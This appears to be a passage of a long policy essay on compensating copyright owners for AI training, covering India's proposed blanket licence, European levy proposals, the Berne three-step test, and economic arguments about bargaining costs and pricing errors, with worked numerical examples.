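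Under the proposal, a developer could train on any copyrighted work it can lawfully access, and no owner could withhold a work. Mondaq's *Mandatory blanket licence for AI training* gives purchased books, subscription databases and publicly available material as examples of lawful access. A developer could therefore buy one copy of a novel and train on it over the author's objection, but the licence would not cover a pirated copy from Books3.

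According to Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025), developers would owe royalties only after launching a model commercially. The royalties would be a percentage of the revenue from AI systems trained on copyrighted content. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and courts could review it. BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* adds that the obligations would be retrospective, presumably to cover models already on the market.

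A single non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, formed by rightsholders and designated by the government, would collect the money. Its members would be copyright societies and similar organisations, one for each class of work, and these would pay the individual owners. Authors who belonged to no society could also claim a share if they registered their works for the purpose.

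At a rate of 2 per cent, a developer that earned $100 million from a model would owe $2 million, whether it had trained on ten thousand novels or ten million. A novelist's payment would depend on how her collecting society divided its share. This is legally a licence to use works, but the developer is charged as it would be under a levy on revenue.

The committee considered a European-style opt-out and rejected it, largely to protect small creators, who may not know that they can opt out, have little bargaining power if they do, and cannot see whether a developer has ignored their opt-out. The committee also worried that widespread opt-outs would leave developers with less representative data. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented. It wanted text and data mining to be free, with a machine-readable opt-out for public web pages and contract terms for everything else.

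The committee had good reasons to think that an opt-out protects small creators badly. These are weaker reasons for denying small creators an opt-out, since those who know how to object would lose that option. The royalty system partly shares the problem, because a creator who has never heard of the opt-out may never hear of the register either.

*One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, a critique of the proposal, notes that the commerce ministry took a different position in February 2024. The ministry was then confident in existing law, which required developers to get permission for commercial uses beyond the statutory exceptions. The critique also faults the committee for proposing new rights without analysing the duties and liabilities that come with them.

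The proposal has since stalled. The committee had promised a second paper, on the ownership of AI output and liability for it, within two months of the first. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported on 4 October that this paper was still not ready. By then the Delhi High Court had ruled in the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI, the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, call the result a narrow escape for OpenAI. Developers will have less reason to support a licence that charges them for training if Indian courts let them train more freely.

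### Three levies

European countries have long used levies for private copying. In 1965 West Germany began charging the makers of tape recorders for the music their customers would record at home. Nobody could police home recording, so the manufacturers paid collecting societies, which shared out the money. Several people now want a similar levy on AI developers.

Kluwer Copyright Blog's *GPT-NL respects copyright* explains why such a levy needs legislation. The contracts behind GPT-NL, a Dutch language model that uses only licensed material, in effect create a levy. But the large commercial developers, whose revenue would make such a system worthwhile, would never join voluntarily.

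Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, proposes a levy on what AI systems produce. *Removing copyright obstacles to AI training while ensuring author remuneration* weighs the goal of paying authors against society's interest in innovation and in unbiased, high-quality AI systems. An output levy is meant to serve both by leaving training free. In journalism, for example, companies that offer or use AI systems capable of replacing human work would pay collecting societies, which would use the money to support human journalists, partly through social and cultural funds.

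This levy makes more sense as compensation for lost work than as a price for using anyone's book. A developer that trained a system entirely on nineteenth-century novels would owe it if the system's stories could replace those of living writers, and a developer that had licensed every work in its corpus would owe it on top of its license fees. A freelance journalist may lose commissions to a chatbot whether or not it was trained on her articles. Creators as a group would have a claim to the money, which distinguishes the levy from a general tax, but an individual creator might have no claim based on her own work.

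Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, proposed a different levy in a March 2026 Financial Times article, *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe*. He complained that European developers work under fragmented laws while their American and Chinese rivals train under permissive rules, partly on European content. His levy would apply to all of them if they operate in Europe. European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content* reports that he suggested developers pay 1 to 1.5 per cent of revenue in return for protection from liability for training on web material.

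At these rates, a company with €2 billion of European revenue would pay €20 million to €30 million a year. Dividing that equally among just the 482,460 works in the Bartz settlement would yield €41 to €62 per work, and a large training corpus contains far more works.

Mensch proposes putting the money into a central European fund instead of dividing it this way. Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026) quotes his plan for the fund to be "dedicated to investing in new content creation" and to support the cultural sector. A novelist would lose her right to sue over training, and would get nothing unless the fund supported her next book. For her, Mistral's levy would amount to free use of her work combined with a tax on developers. European Business Magazine compares the plan to a compulsory purchase order, but a landowner under such an order is paid for her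 own land.

There is still a case for spending the money on new work. A study for the European Parliament (2025) argues, much as Goldstein and Salib do, that copyright should encourage future creation rather than insure the income from existing works. But an author writes her next novel partly because she expects it to earn money, and a grant depends on the judgement of whoever runs the fund.

Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) would give creators a firmer claim. The European think tank published the proposal on 10 November for a European Commission consultation. It consulted Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, among others, while developing the plan, so some of the companies that would pay had a chance to influence it.

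Companies would pay a percentage of the revenue they earn in the EU from supplying access to models trained on publicly available content, wherever the training took place. This avoids a weakness of copyright, which applies country by country and so may not let a European owner object to copies made in Texas. Research and the release of open-source models would be exempt, but a company that supplied an open-source model commercially would have to pay.

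In exchange, owners could no longer use Article 4 to keep publicly available content out of training. They could still refuse training use by putting a work behind a paywall or another access control. A novel sold as an ebook would remain under its owner's control, but a blogger who objected to AI training would have to restrict human readers' access as well. The plan would not change the rules on retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up documents while it answers a question.

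Most of the money would go to creators and rightsholders through collecting organisations, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers, who could not waive their claim. This makes the claim an inalienable right of the kind Calabresi and Melamed described. The guaranteed share matters partly because licensing under Article 4 pays rightsholders, who are not necessarily the authors, according to research that Rijo (2026) reports on in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*.

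A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects. This share works more like a cultural tax than compensation, although these institutions look after much of the material that developers use. An earlier version of the idea, in Open Future's *Beyond AI and copyright*, would also have funded public AI systems. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* criticises the Indian plan for paying only registered rightsholders and ignoring these wider sources of information.

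Open Future has not settled the size of the shares, where the exemption for open models ends, or how to measure what it calls "deemed model access". The term probably covers cases where a company builds a model into its own search engine or word processor, so nobody buys access separately and there is no obvious revenue on which to charge a percentage.

| Scheme | Who sets the price | When | What developers pay on | Does the bill depend on which works they used? |
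|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gans's lost-profits claim | A court | After the harm | The creator's lost profits | Yes |
| India's mandatory licence | A government-appointed committee | In advance | Revenue from AI trained on copyrighted works | Only on whether they used any copyrighted works |
| Senftleben's output levy | Legislation or an official tariff | In advance | Offering or using AI that can replace human work | No |
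| Mistral's levy | EU legislation | In advance | Revenue in Europe | No |
| Open Future's levy | EU legislation | In advance | EU revenue from model access | Only on whether they used publicly available content |

### The three-step test

International law limits how far a country can replace consent with payment. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, requires its members to give foreign authors the exclusive right to authorise copying. Article 9(2) allows exceptions that pass what is known as the three-step test. An exception must apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, contains a very similar test.

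The convention expressly allows compulsory licences for broadcasting and for recordings of music, but not for AI training, so India's licence would have to pass the test. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Remuneration for use of works in text and data mining* describes a European proposal by C. Geiger and V. Iaia to replace the exception for commercial text and data mining with a scheme that pays creators. That scheme would also have to pass the test.

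A WTO panel gave the most detailed official reading of the test in 2000, in a dispute over an American law that let many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying. It decided that a "special case" must be clearly defined and narrow in reach. The exemption for businesses failed, partly because it covered about 70 per cent of eating and drinking places and nearly half of shops. India's training licence may well be too broad as well, because it would cover every kind of work and every commercial developer, though supporters of such a licence can argue that training is a single, well-defined use.

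Normal exploitation is probably the hardest condition to meet. The panel asked whether the exempted use competes with the ways owners normally earn money from their right, including ways likely to become important. Some publishers already sell licences for training, and a statutory licence would replace their negotiated prices with an official one. Supporters can reply that no such market exists for most works, and that developers pay for licences partly because they fear the law requires them. Judge Alsup took a similar view when he held that American authors have no entitlement to a market in training licences. The supporters' argument is convincing for an old forum post, but much less so for a newspaper archive that several developers have paid to use.

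Commentators disagree about whether payment can cure a conflict with normal exploitation. The delegates who added the test to the convention in 1967 illustrated it with photocopying. Making a very large number of copies would conflict with normal exploitation and could not be allowed. Making a fairly large number for use in industry might be acceptable if the users paid equitable remuneration, and a few copies for individual or scientific use could be free. Payment therefore makes a difference only in the intermediate case. Opponents of a statutory licence can argue that copying millions of entire books is the extreme case. But nobody reads the copies in a training corpus, so they do not replace book purchases as photocopies do.

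In a 2008 declaration, a group of copyright scholars argued that courts should weigh the three conditions together, and that adequate compensation can help show that an exception does not conflict with normal exploitation. A statutory licence with a fair rate would have a good chance of passing on this reading, but the WTO panel treated each condition as a separate requirement.

Payment helps most with the last condition, unreasonable prejudice, but the rate must still be reasonable, and it matters who receives the money. Berne protects the author's interests, while TRIPS refers to the right holder's. Paying all of a novel's royalties to its publisher might therefore satisfy TRIPS but leave the author with a complaint under Berne. Open Future's guaranteed share for authors would help answer that complaint. India's registration requirement raises a separate problem, because Berne forbids countries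 to make authors' rights depend on formalities. An author who does not register receives nothing in return for losing her veto, though the committee's defenders could say that registration only lets the collecting bodies know whom to pay.

Senftleben has argued that text and data mining may fall outside the treaties altogether, because a computer that analyses works does not use their expression as a reader would. If so, countries can let developers train freely and add whatever levy they like. Otherwise, free training would have to pass the test even in a country that imposed an output levy.

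Open Future's plan looks safer than India's, because owners who charge for access would keep control and could go on selling licences. The plan is weaker for content that publishers let readers see for free but license to developers for a fee. A legislature could reduce the risk further by limiting a statutory licence to works that nobody offers to license for training on reasonable terms.

The consequences of breaking the treaty rules may be milder than their wording implies. Berne lets each country treat its own authors as it likes, and under WTO rules only governments can bring a complaint. After losing the case about bars and shops, the United States left its exemption in place and paid the European side $3.3 million to cover three years. A European levy would face a stricter check because the EU has written the three-step test into its own copyright directives. Courts there can apply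 the test in ordinary lawsuits unless the legislature changes those directives too.

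## The argument from bargaining costs

Even if the treaties let a country replace consent with payment, its legislators need a reason to do so. Supporters of liability rules usually point to the cost of bargaining. Their argument has three premises:

1. A training corpus needs a very large number of works.
2. Each work adds only a little to the finished model.
3. Finding a work's owner and agreeing terms with her costs more than the work adds.

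If all three are true, a developer that needs consent will leave out works whose owners would have been happy to sell, and both sides will lose. Stout, Manne and Corbeille (2023) warn in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, submitted to the Copyright Office, that item-by-item licensing could thwart technologies of great public value. They say this even though they doubt that current law lets developers train without licences.

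### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a developer wants to train on one million works. Each is worth $40 to the developer and costs its owner $10 in lost sales, so using all of them creates a net gain of $30 million.

Suppose the developer needs consent, and clearing each work costs $60, including the search, correspondence and contract. No deals happen, because nobody will spend $60 to gain $30, and the $30 million is lost even though every owner would have accepted $15. Now suppose a statute sets a price of $20 a work, and administration costs the developer another $4. Each owner gains $10 after lost sales, the developer gains $16 a work, and together they gain $26 million.

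| Cost of clearing one work | Total gain if owners must consent | Total gain under the payment scheme |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | Nothing | $26 million |
| $20 | $10 million | $26 million |
| $4 | $26 million | $26 million |
| $1 | $29 million | $26 million |

Once clearance costs less than $30, owners and developers make deals, and a consent rule no longer blocks training. The consent rule still produces less than the payment scheme until clearance costs less than $4.

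Free use creates more value than the payment scheme in every row. It creates the full $30 million because nobody has to bargain or run a scheme. Bargaining costs are therefore a reason not to require consent, but they do not by themselves justify making developers pay. Supporters of payment have to add that authors deserve the money or will write less without it. They can also point out that a price per work stops a developer from using a work when its gain would be smaller than the owner's loss.

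### How many works, and what each one adds

*Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Lutes 2025) collects the views of economists whom the Copyright Office convened. Abhishek Nagaraj's chapter supports the first two premises. Larger and better corpora generally produce better models, but after a certain point each extra item improves the model less.

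However, the cost of negotiating depends more on the number of owners than on the number of works. If a contract costs $6,000 to negotiate and covers 300 works, clearance costs $20 a work, and the deal in the example goes ahead. HarperCollins, with about 19,500 titles on the Bartz works list, could spread the cost over far more works, while a novelist who has self-published one book cannot spread it. A consent rule is therefore unlikely to stop training altogether, and most of the works it blocks will belong to small owners.

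Some models need data from only a few owners. The economists in Lutes's volume call a model "bounded" if its developer can easily identify the sources of its training data. Their example is a program that helps to plot a television series and learns only from that show's old scripts and viewership data. They expect the parties to negotiate efficiently in such cases. Their example of a general-purpose model is Adobe's image generator, Firefly, for which Adobe could draw on its own library of stock images. Firefly shows that a developer can build a large model without unauthorised material, though Nagaraj wants research on how much quality such models lose.

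The second premise raises a difficulty about value. Dropping one novel from a training corpus will have no noticeable effect on the model, but dropping every novel will probably make it write worse fiction. The $40 in the example is an average, and a developer that bargains with owners one at a time will offer each less, because it can do without any one of them. Nagaraj makes the same point about whole categories of text. If newspapers could refuse and online forums could not, the newspapers' bargaining power would depend on how much worse a model gets when it learns about current events from forums alone.

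For some works, no deal is the right result. In his chapter in Lutes's volume, Adam Jaffe writes that a market may be missing because bargaining costs too much or because the works are worth less to developers than to their owners. Suppose that one more work would add $8 to the model's value and cost its owner $10. The parties would not trade even if bargaining were free. Under a blanket licence, the developer would use the work anyway because adding it does not increase the bill, and society would lose $2 plus the cost of administration. The lack of licences for millions of forum posts is therefore weak evidence of a market failure.

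### Owners nobody can find

The third premise is strongest for works whose owners a developer cannot trace. A publisher may have closed, or an author's copyright may have passed to a nephew who has never heard of her books. Jaffe notes that many people who own rights in material on the internet do not know it.

Money can solve part of this problem, since owners claimed about 91 per cent of the books in the Bartz settlement. But those books were all registered, and $3,000 gives people a good reason to come forward, while few would do so for $20.

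For many owners the sum would be much smaller than that. Jaffe observes that if an owner's payment is close to zero, five minutes of her time would be worth more to her than the money she would get by opting in. She would not spend five minutes opting out either, so the default applies to her work under either rule. If such owners do not care whether developers use their work, an opt-out rule gives the right to the party that values it. If they mildly prefer to keep their work out, and that preference is worth more than the work adds to a model, an opt-in rule is better. Jaffe calls for research on how indifferent these owners are.

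A payment scheme lets training go ahead before anyone has found the missing owners, but somebody still has to trace them before they can be paid. Jaffe thinks administration could consume the vast majority of the revenue from a statutory licence covering everything on the internet. The $4 in the example may be realistic for books and much too low for blog posts. A scheme can keep its costs down by paying only owners who register, but it then comes close to allowing free use of everyone else's work.

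Some proposals would deal with missing owners while keeping a consent rule for the rest. *More Property Rules Than Property?* proposes a "reasonable search defense", under which an owner could not get an injunction against someone who infringed by accident after a proper search. This would encourage users to search and owners to make themselves easy to find. According to RightsTech's *Could a 'Learnright' Be the Solution to the AI vs. Copyright Question?*, the register in the learnright proposal would similarly give developers enough information to locate an owner and negotiate.

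### Divided ownership and hold-outs

Finding the owners does not help much if any one of them can refuse. After communism, many Moscow shops stood empty while the street kiosks in front of them were full of goods. Heller (1998), in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, argued that the shops were empty because too many parties had the right to keep others out of each one, and none of them could use it alone. Unlike a common pasture, which is overused because too many people may graze it, such a resource is underused, and Heller called it an anticommons.

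Music is a good example of divided ownership. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) describes how Taylor Swift's first label owned the recordings of her first six albums while she kept her rights in the songs. A developer that wanted to use one of those recordings would have needed consent from both Swift and the label.

The French economist Augustin Cournot worked out in 1838 what happens when separate sellers control things that a buyer needs together, such as the copper and zinc in brass. Suppose that 100 developers want a recording and that the most each would pay ranges evenly from $1 to $100. A single owner earns the most by charging $50, and about 50 developers buy. If *n* owners set their prices separately, each charges 100/(*n* + 1) dollars. Two owners charge about $33 each, or $67 in total, and only a third of the developers buy. With nine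 owners, the total price is $90 and ten developers buy. The total rises because each owner sets her price without counting the sales that the others lose. The owners' combined revenue falls from $2,500 with one owner to about $2,200 with two and $900 with nine.

This reasoning applies to several rights in one work but does not carry over easily to a whole corpus. A brass maker needs both metals, but a developer that wants a model to write fiction does not need any particular novel. If one novelist holds out for $10,000, the developer can use someone else's book. She has little power to hold up the project because her veto covers only one work in a million.

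She has far more power once the developer has finished training. If she can get a court to order the deletion of the model, she can demand a share of what the model cost to build, regardless of what her book added. Justice Kennedy had a similar worry about patents on small components. *More Property Rules Than Property?* suggests that courts refuse injunctions to owners who will not bargain in good faith. This would remove the hold-out's leverage, though a judge would have to distinguish a hold-out from an author who objects on principle and does not want to bargain.

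Advocates of the bargaining-cost argument sometimes overlook the difference between one work and a corpus. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, argues that opt-in would create so many "veto-holders" that nobody could use data effectively, and calls this an anticommons. Meta, which trains models on such data, paid for the study, and the Lisbon Council, a think tank, published it. Biga estimates that unrestricted mining could add €1.2 trillion of output by 2035. He estimates that the European opt-out would preserve €942 billion of this, which opt-in would lose, and that opt-outs would forfeit the remaining €258 billion. These figures add up only if opt-in would forfeit the entire €1.2 trillion. The estimate therefore assumes that licensing would achieve practically nothing, which is the main point in dispute.

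The original example is also open to doubt. Sawers (2010) argues in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia* that Moscow had so many kiosks because a kiosk needs less capital than a shop and credit was scarce. Taxes, corruption and organised crime also discouraged people from building larger businesses.

### The licences signed so far

Developers and rightsholders had made about 280 deals by April 2026, according to Jurcys and Fenwick. The Associated Press licensed part of its news archive to OpenAI in 2023. News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, later signed an agreement with OpenAI reportedly worth more than $250 million over several years. OpenAI also has agreements with the Financial Times, Le Monde, Axel Springer and Reddit. Perplexity, an AI search company, licensed articles from USA Today and more than 200 local newspapers through a single contract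 with their owner, Gannett.

Although there are many deals, we cannot infer from the sums what developers would pay for training alone, because the deals can cover other uses. News Corp is selling new articles as well as old ones, and a chatbot can use the new ones to answer questions about today's news. Disney's December 2025 agreement with OpenAI concerned the use of its characters in the video generator Sora.

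Almost all the sellers are large. A news company can threaten to sue if a developer will not pay, but as Jurcys and Fenwick point out, a blogger or a photographer cannot. They also report musicians' complaints that labels negotiate with AI companies without consulting them and do not reveal how they will divide the money. With the $6,000 contract in the example, too, owners with large catalogues get individual deals, and creators are paid only if their own contracts entitle them to a share.

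Books are a partial exception. In late 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a title for a three-year training licence, half of the $5,000 the AI company would pay. A developer paying that much can easily afford another $60 a title for clearance. The bargaining-cost argument fails for any book that commands such a price, and works best for material worth a few dollars or less.

The timing of licensing also matters. The music generators Suno and Udio trained on recordings without permission, faced lawsuits, and only then signed licences with Warner Music. One of Suno's investors said he probably would not have invested if the company had started with label deals, because he thought it needed to build the product without constraints. This suggests that an established company can afford licences that would have deterred its first investors. But it may just mean that investors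 prefer free inputs.

### Prices that software can read

For material on the web, machine-readable terms could reduce the cost of clearance to a fraction of a cent. A publisher states its conditions once, in code, and a developer's crawler (the program that collects web pages) checks them before it copies anything. The oldest convention of this kind, robots.txt, lets a website list the pages that crawlers should not visit, but crawlers can ignore it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working group on expressing preferences about AI.

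Pay-per-crawl systems let websites charge crawlers for access. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, introduced one in 2025. A website can answer a crawler with a code that means "payment required", and the crawler receives the page only if its operator agrees to pay. Posting a price costs a website almost nothing, so the number of sites that post one is poor evidence that a market exists. Better evidence would be how much developers pay and how many of them take pages without paying.

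A crawler can avoid a pay-per-crawl charge by posing as an ordinary reader. In a December 2025 lawsuit, The New York Times alleged that Perplexity had kept scraping its articles despite repeated demands to stop. If that is true, Perplexity already knew the newspaper's terms, and making those terms easier to communicate would not have helped. Pay-per-crawl, like a machine-readable opt-out, also protects only the copy on the owner's site.

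Machine-readable terms would also make liability rules work better. Jaffe argues that a statutory licence is attractive mainly because developers can be certain that they may use everything, a certainty that opt-outs would normally remove. If a tag in a page's code identified the excluded works, a statutory licence could allow opt-outs at little cost.

Jurcys and Fenwick go further and propose "agentic copyright", in which an AI agent acting for a creator would negotiate access, credit and payment with agents acting for users. If this reduced the cost of clearance from $60 to $1 in the worked example, consent would produce $29 million, more than the payment scheme would.

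Jurcys and Fenwick expect markets of bargaining agents to fail in new ways, through miscoordination, conflict and collusion. For example, thousands of novelists' agents that run on the same model might all settle on the same high price without any novelist intending it. They therefore want legal rules, technical controls and a body that supervises the market as a whole. They also recall that scholars predicted that digital rights management, in the 1990s, and later blockchains would make licensing frictionless. Bargaining agents have the advantage of handling unusual requests, but they cannot help an owner who does not know that she owns anything. An agent would also need to know whether the novelist or her publisher holds the training rights, which old publishing contracts often leave unclear.

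### Merges: strong rights and private institutions

Copyright owners were reducing bargaining costs long before they had software to do it. Besen and Kirby (1989), in *Compensating Creators of Intellectual Property*, explain that when each use of a work is worth little compared with the cost of enforcement, owners get nothing unless they cooperate. They therefore form collecting societies, which license many owners' works together. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in BMI v. CBS (1979), ASCAP had 22,000 members and licensed three million compositions, mostly through blanket licences. A radio station could therefore sign one contract instead of thousands.

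Merges (1996), in *Contracting into liability rules*, built an argument for property rules on examples like this. Companies that trade rights repeatedly, which he called repeat players, have good reason to invest in institutions that make trading cheaper. These institutions set prices by their own rules, so their members in effect exchange a property rule for a liability rule of their own design. The owners' right to refuse pushes everyone to invest. Merges concluded that Congress should not create a compulsory licence for the multimedia industry, which was then complaining about the cost of clearing digital content.

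*The Anti-Commons Revisited* (Barnett, 2016) supports this view with a survey of the pools in which American companies have shared intellectual property since 1900. It finds little evidence of lasting deadlock and plenty of evidence that owners or intermediaries prevent it, unless antitrust law hinders them. Barnett also notes that business spending on research rose from 1.2 per cent of American output in 1982 to just under 1.6 per cent in 2011, a period of intense patenting and litigation. This is weak evidence, since spending might have risen faster with fewer patents, and Barnett accepts that other factors influenced it.

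Most of Barnett's cases involve patents in industries such as cars, aircraft and oil refining, where a modest number of companies dealt with each other for decades. Publishers and record labels resemble those companies, but a novelist with one book does not. ASCAP is the better precedent for her because it brought together thousands of individual songwriters. But radio stations play songs every day and need a licence for as long as they broadcast, whereas an AI developer may copy a book once and never need it again.

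A more basic problem with applying the argument to training in the United States is that Merges assumed owners have strong rights to begin with. Since Bartz, a developer has had reason to think that it can buy a second-hand novel, scan it and train on it without permission, so it has little need for a body that sells training licences for books. If no such body emerges under these conditions, that will not refute Merges.

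### Would a compulsory price stop these markets?

A statutory price caps what anyone will pay for the bare right to train, so News Corp could not charge more than the official rate for it. Compulsory licensing would also remove the pressure that Merges considered essential, because developers would not need private licensing bodies and owners would gain little by building them. Stout and colleagues point out that all our experience comes from models trained on vast amounts of unlicensed work. If developers had to obtain licences, they might find new business models, but a compulsory price would remove their reason to look for them.

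In reply to Merges, Lemley (2012) shows in *Contracting Around Liability Rules* that companies also bargain their way out of liability rules. Merges's evidence had suggested that a bad property rule is easier to correct than a bad liability rule, because owners can agree to give up a veto, while everyone is stuck with a price that a legislature got wrong. A Jotwell review of Kristelia García's work gives further examples of companies replacing legal terms by contract. American law lets owners have infringing videos taken down after upload, but YouTube's Content ID system lets them block the upload. In 2012 the radio company Clear Channel agreed to pay the record label Big Machine when its stations played the label's recordings, although no statute required it to.

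Contracts of this kind would probably survive a statutory training licence. India's proposal requires lawful access, so a newspaper could still charge for its archive, and a developer might pay extra for clean files or for permission to quote articles in a chatbot's answers. But these contracts also cost money to negotiate. Large owners would make deals under either rule, while most small owners would get only what the statute gave them, so the choice of rule matters a great deal to small owners.

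Jaffe mainly objects that compulsory licensing is unnecessary for reducing bargaining costs. Those costs fall because negotiation happens in one place, and a voluntary body can arrange that too. The U.S. Copyright Office likewise expects collective licensing to replace what might be millions of transactions with a manageable number. It recommended letting the market develop without intervention, according to Mondaq's *US Copyright Office Issues Part 3 Pre-Publication Report on Generative AI*. Lowenstein's *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training* adds that the Office would consider compulsory licences only where the market has clearly failed.

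Jaffe thinks compulsion needs further justification, such as public benefits that neither side considers when bargaining, or owners with too much market power. As an example of a response to bargaining costs, Stout and colleagues cite the compulsory licence for mechanical reproductions of music, which Congress created in the age of the player piano. According to Jaffe, the licence's stated purpose was to limit market power, so it is a doubtful precedent for training.

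Jaffe's objection is weaker for owners who will never join a voluntary body because joining is not worth five minutes of their time. Limiting a compulsory licence to works that nobody offers on reasonable terms would leave existing deals alone. But if an owner offered her book for a million dollars, a tribunal would again have to decide what the book is worth to judge whether the offer was reasonable.

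## The argument from pricing errors

Defenders of property rules doubt that a tribunal can tell what a book is worth. An owner knows at least roughly what price she would accept, while the tribunal has to guess. If the guess is too low, developers will use works whose owners lose more than the developers gain. If it is too high, developers will leave out works they should have used. A property rule avoids both errors, because a deal happens only if both sides prefer it.

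Krier and Schwab (1995), in *Property Rules and Liability Rules*, illustrate pricing errors with the example of a polluter who could stop for $100,000 and whose smoke does $120,000 of damage. If a judge puts the damage at $90,000, the polluter pays and carries on, and society is $20,000 worse off than if he had stopped. Krier and Schwab credit the point to the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky. They complain that other scholars had compared realistic bargaining, with all its costs, to imaginary courts that never get a price wrong. Where bargaining is expensive and courts also price badly, neither rule works. Krier and Schwab label that case "hopeless" in their table, and training data may be an example of it.

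The owner's advantage over a tribunal in estimating a loss depends on the kind of loss. A novelist who hates the thought of helping an AI company knows how strongly she feels, and no tribunal can measure that. But she has little idea how many sales she will lose to a future model, and a publisher with records for thousands of titles could probably make a better estimate. The argument is therefore strongest for owners who object to the use itself.

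### Charging the average

Kaplow and Shavell (1996) replied in *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules* that a liability rule can beat a property rule even when courts have only limited information about harm. If bargaining is impossible, a price equal to the average loss improves on a ban, even if the court doesn't know what each owner loses.

Hylton (2005), in *Property Rules and Liability Rules, Once Again*, illustrates the argument with bicycles. Half the owners value their bicycles at $85 and half at $65, and a court that cannot tell them apart awards the market price of $75 for each bicycle taken. Half the potential takers value a bicycle at $100 and half at $25. Under a ban, every bicycle stays with its owner. If taking is free, even people who value a bicycle at $25 will take it from owners who value it far more. At a price of $75, only the $100 takers go ahead, and each taking creates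 $25 of value on average. The court misjudges every owner's loss, but the price still makes takers act on what they know about their own gains.

In Hylton's example, the people who take bicycles value them more than any owner does. That may not be true of training. Suppose again that a developer wants a million works, each worth $40 to it, but that 10 per cent of the owners would lose $200 and the rest would lose $10. If the developer pays the average loss of $29 plus $4 of administration, each work costs it $33, so it uses all of them.

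| Rule | Works used | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Owners must consent; clearing a work costs $60 | None | Nothing |
| Developer pays $29 for every work | 1,000,000 | $7 million |
| Owners must consent; clearing a work costs $20 | 900,000 | $9 million |
| Developer pays $29, but leaves out the owners who would lose $200 | 900,000 | $23.4 million |

Kaplow and Shavell are right about the first two rows, since $7 million is better than nothing. But the average price wastes $16.4 million by letting the developer use 100,000 works worth $40 each to it that cost their owners $200 each. It also transfers $17.1 million to the other 900,000 owners from those who lose $200 each and receive only $29.

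The reply depends on several conditions, one of which is that the official gets the average loss right. If a fifth of the owners would lose $200, the average loss is $48. A developer that had to pay $48 would use nothing, which is the right result because using everything would destroy $12 million after administrative costs. An official who still believed the average was $29 would allow that loss. Random mistakes about individual owners do little harm to the argument, but a price that is always too low defeats it.

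The average also has to be taken over the works developers use, because developers don't choose books at random. If they prefer popular recent novels, and the owners of those novels have the most sales to lose, an average over all books will be too low for the ones they choose.

The argument also depends on bargaining being expensive. In the example, requiring consent produces more value than charging the average price if clearing a work costs less than about $22, assuming that developers spend this only on deals they complete. As Hylton recounts, Kaplow and Shavell found that neither rule is generally better when the parties can bargain but do not know each other's price limits.

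Finally, owners must not spend much to escape the price. An author who expects to lose $171 would spend up to that much to keep her book away from developers, perhaps by taking free chapters off her website. Hylton counts such precautions, along with weaker reasons to invest in property, among the costs of letting people take things at a set price. Kaplow and Shavell accept a version of this point for possessions, since if the law let people take each other's cars for a fee, the victims could take them back in the same way. They defend liability rules mainly for pollution and accidents. Training is closer to pollution in this respect, because the author still has her book afterwards.

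Ayres and Goldbart, in *A Critique of 'Tangibility' as the Basis for Property Rules*, go further than Kaplow and Shavell by arguing that courts can adjust damages so that liability rules outperform property rules even for possessions, as long as the more efficient party gets to choose. In the training example, the owners are that party, because their losses vary and the developer's gain does not. If owners could opt out of the $29 scheme for free, those who would lose $200 would leave and those who would lose $10 would stay, which produces the full $23.4 million. But this gives the decision back to owners, as defenders of property rules wanted. It also fails if owners who would lose only $10 opt out in the hope of a better offer, or if those who would lose $200 never hear about the scheme.

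### Lost profits

A liability rule meant to make developers weigh their gains against owners' losses would naturally set the price at the owner's loss. Joshua Gans would base the price on what a creator would have earned had the AI not existed. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (Chhabria, 2025), Judge Chhabria preferred to compare the world as it is with one in which developers had built language models without training them on copyrighted books.

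The choice of comparison can completely change the size of the loss. Suppose AI reduces a thriller writer's income from $20,000 to $14,000. Compared with a world without AI, she has lost $6,000. If models trained only on out-of-copyright books would have written duller thrillers and reduced her income to $18,000, training on copyrighted books has cost her $4,000. But if the developer had left out only her books, its model would have been just as good and she would still be earning $14,000, so by that comparison she has lost nothing.

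Chhabria's comparison measures how unlicensed training as a practice affects authors, which seems the right thing to measure for a rule that covers every developer. But somebody has to estimate how well a model that nobody built would have written, and how readers would have responded to its books.

Most of the writer's loss comes from the flood of competing books, a harm Chhabria called market dilution. He expected the effect to vary by type of book. Machine-written gardening guides, romances and spy novels might sell in place of human ones, but readers of a celebrity's memoir want that celebrity's own account. He thought dilution probably wouldn't hurt Agatha Christie's sales but might keep the next Agatha Christie from ever getting noticed.

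Chhabria listed four questions that the plaintiffs in Kadrey had left open: whether Meta's model could write such books, whether those books competed with the plaintiffs' own, how many sales the competition took, and how much of this would have happened even if developers could not copy the plaintiffs' books. Meta's expert, by contrast, found no discernible effect on sales shortly after Llama 3's release.

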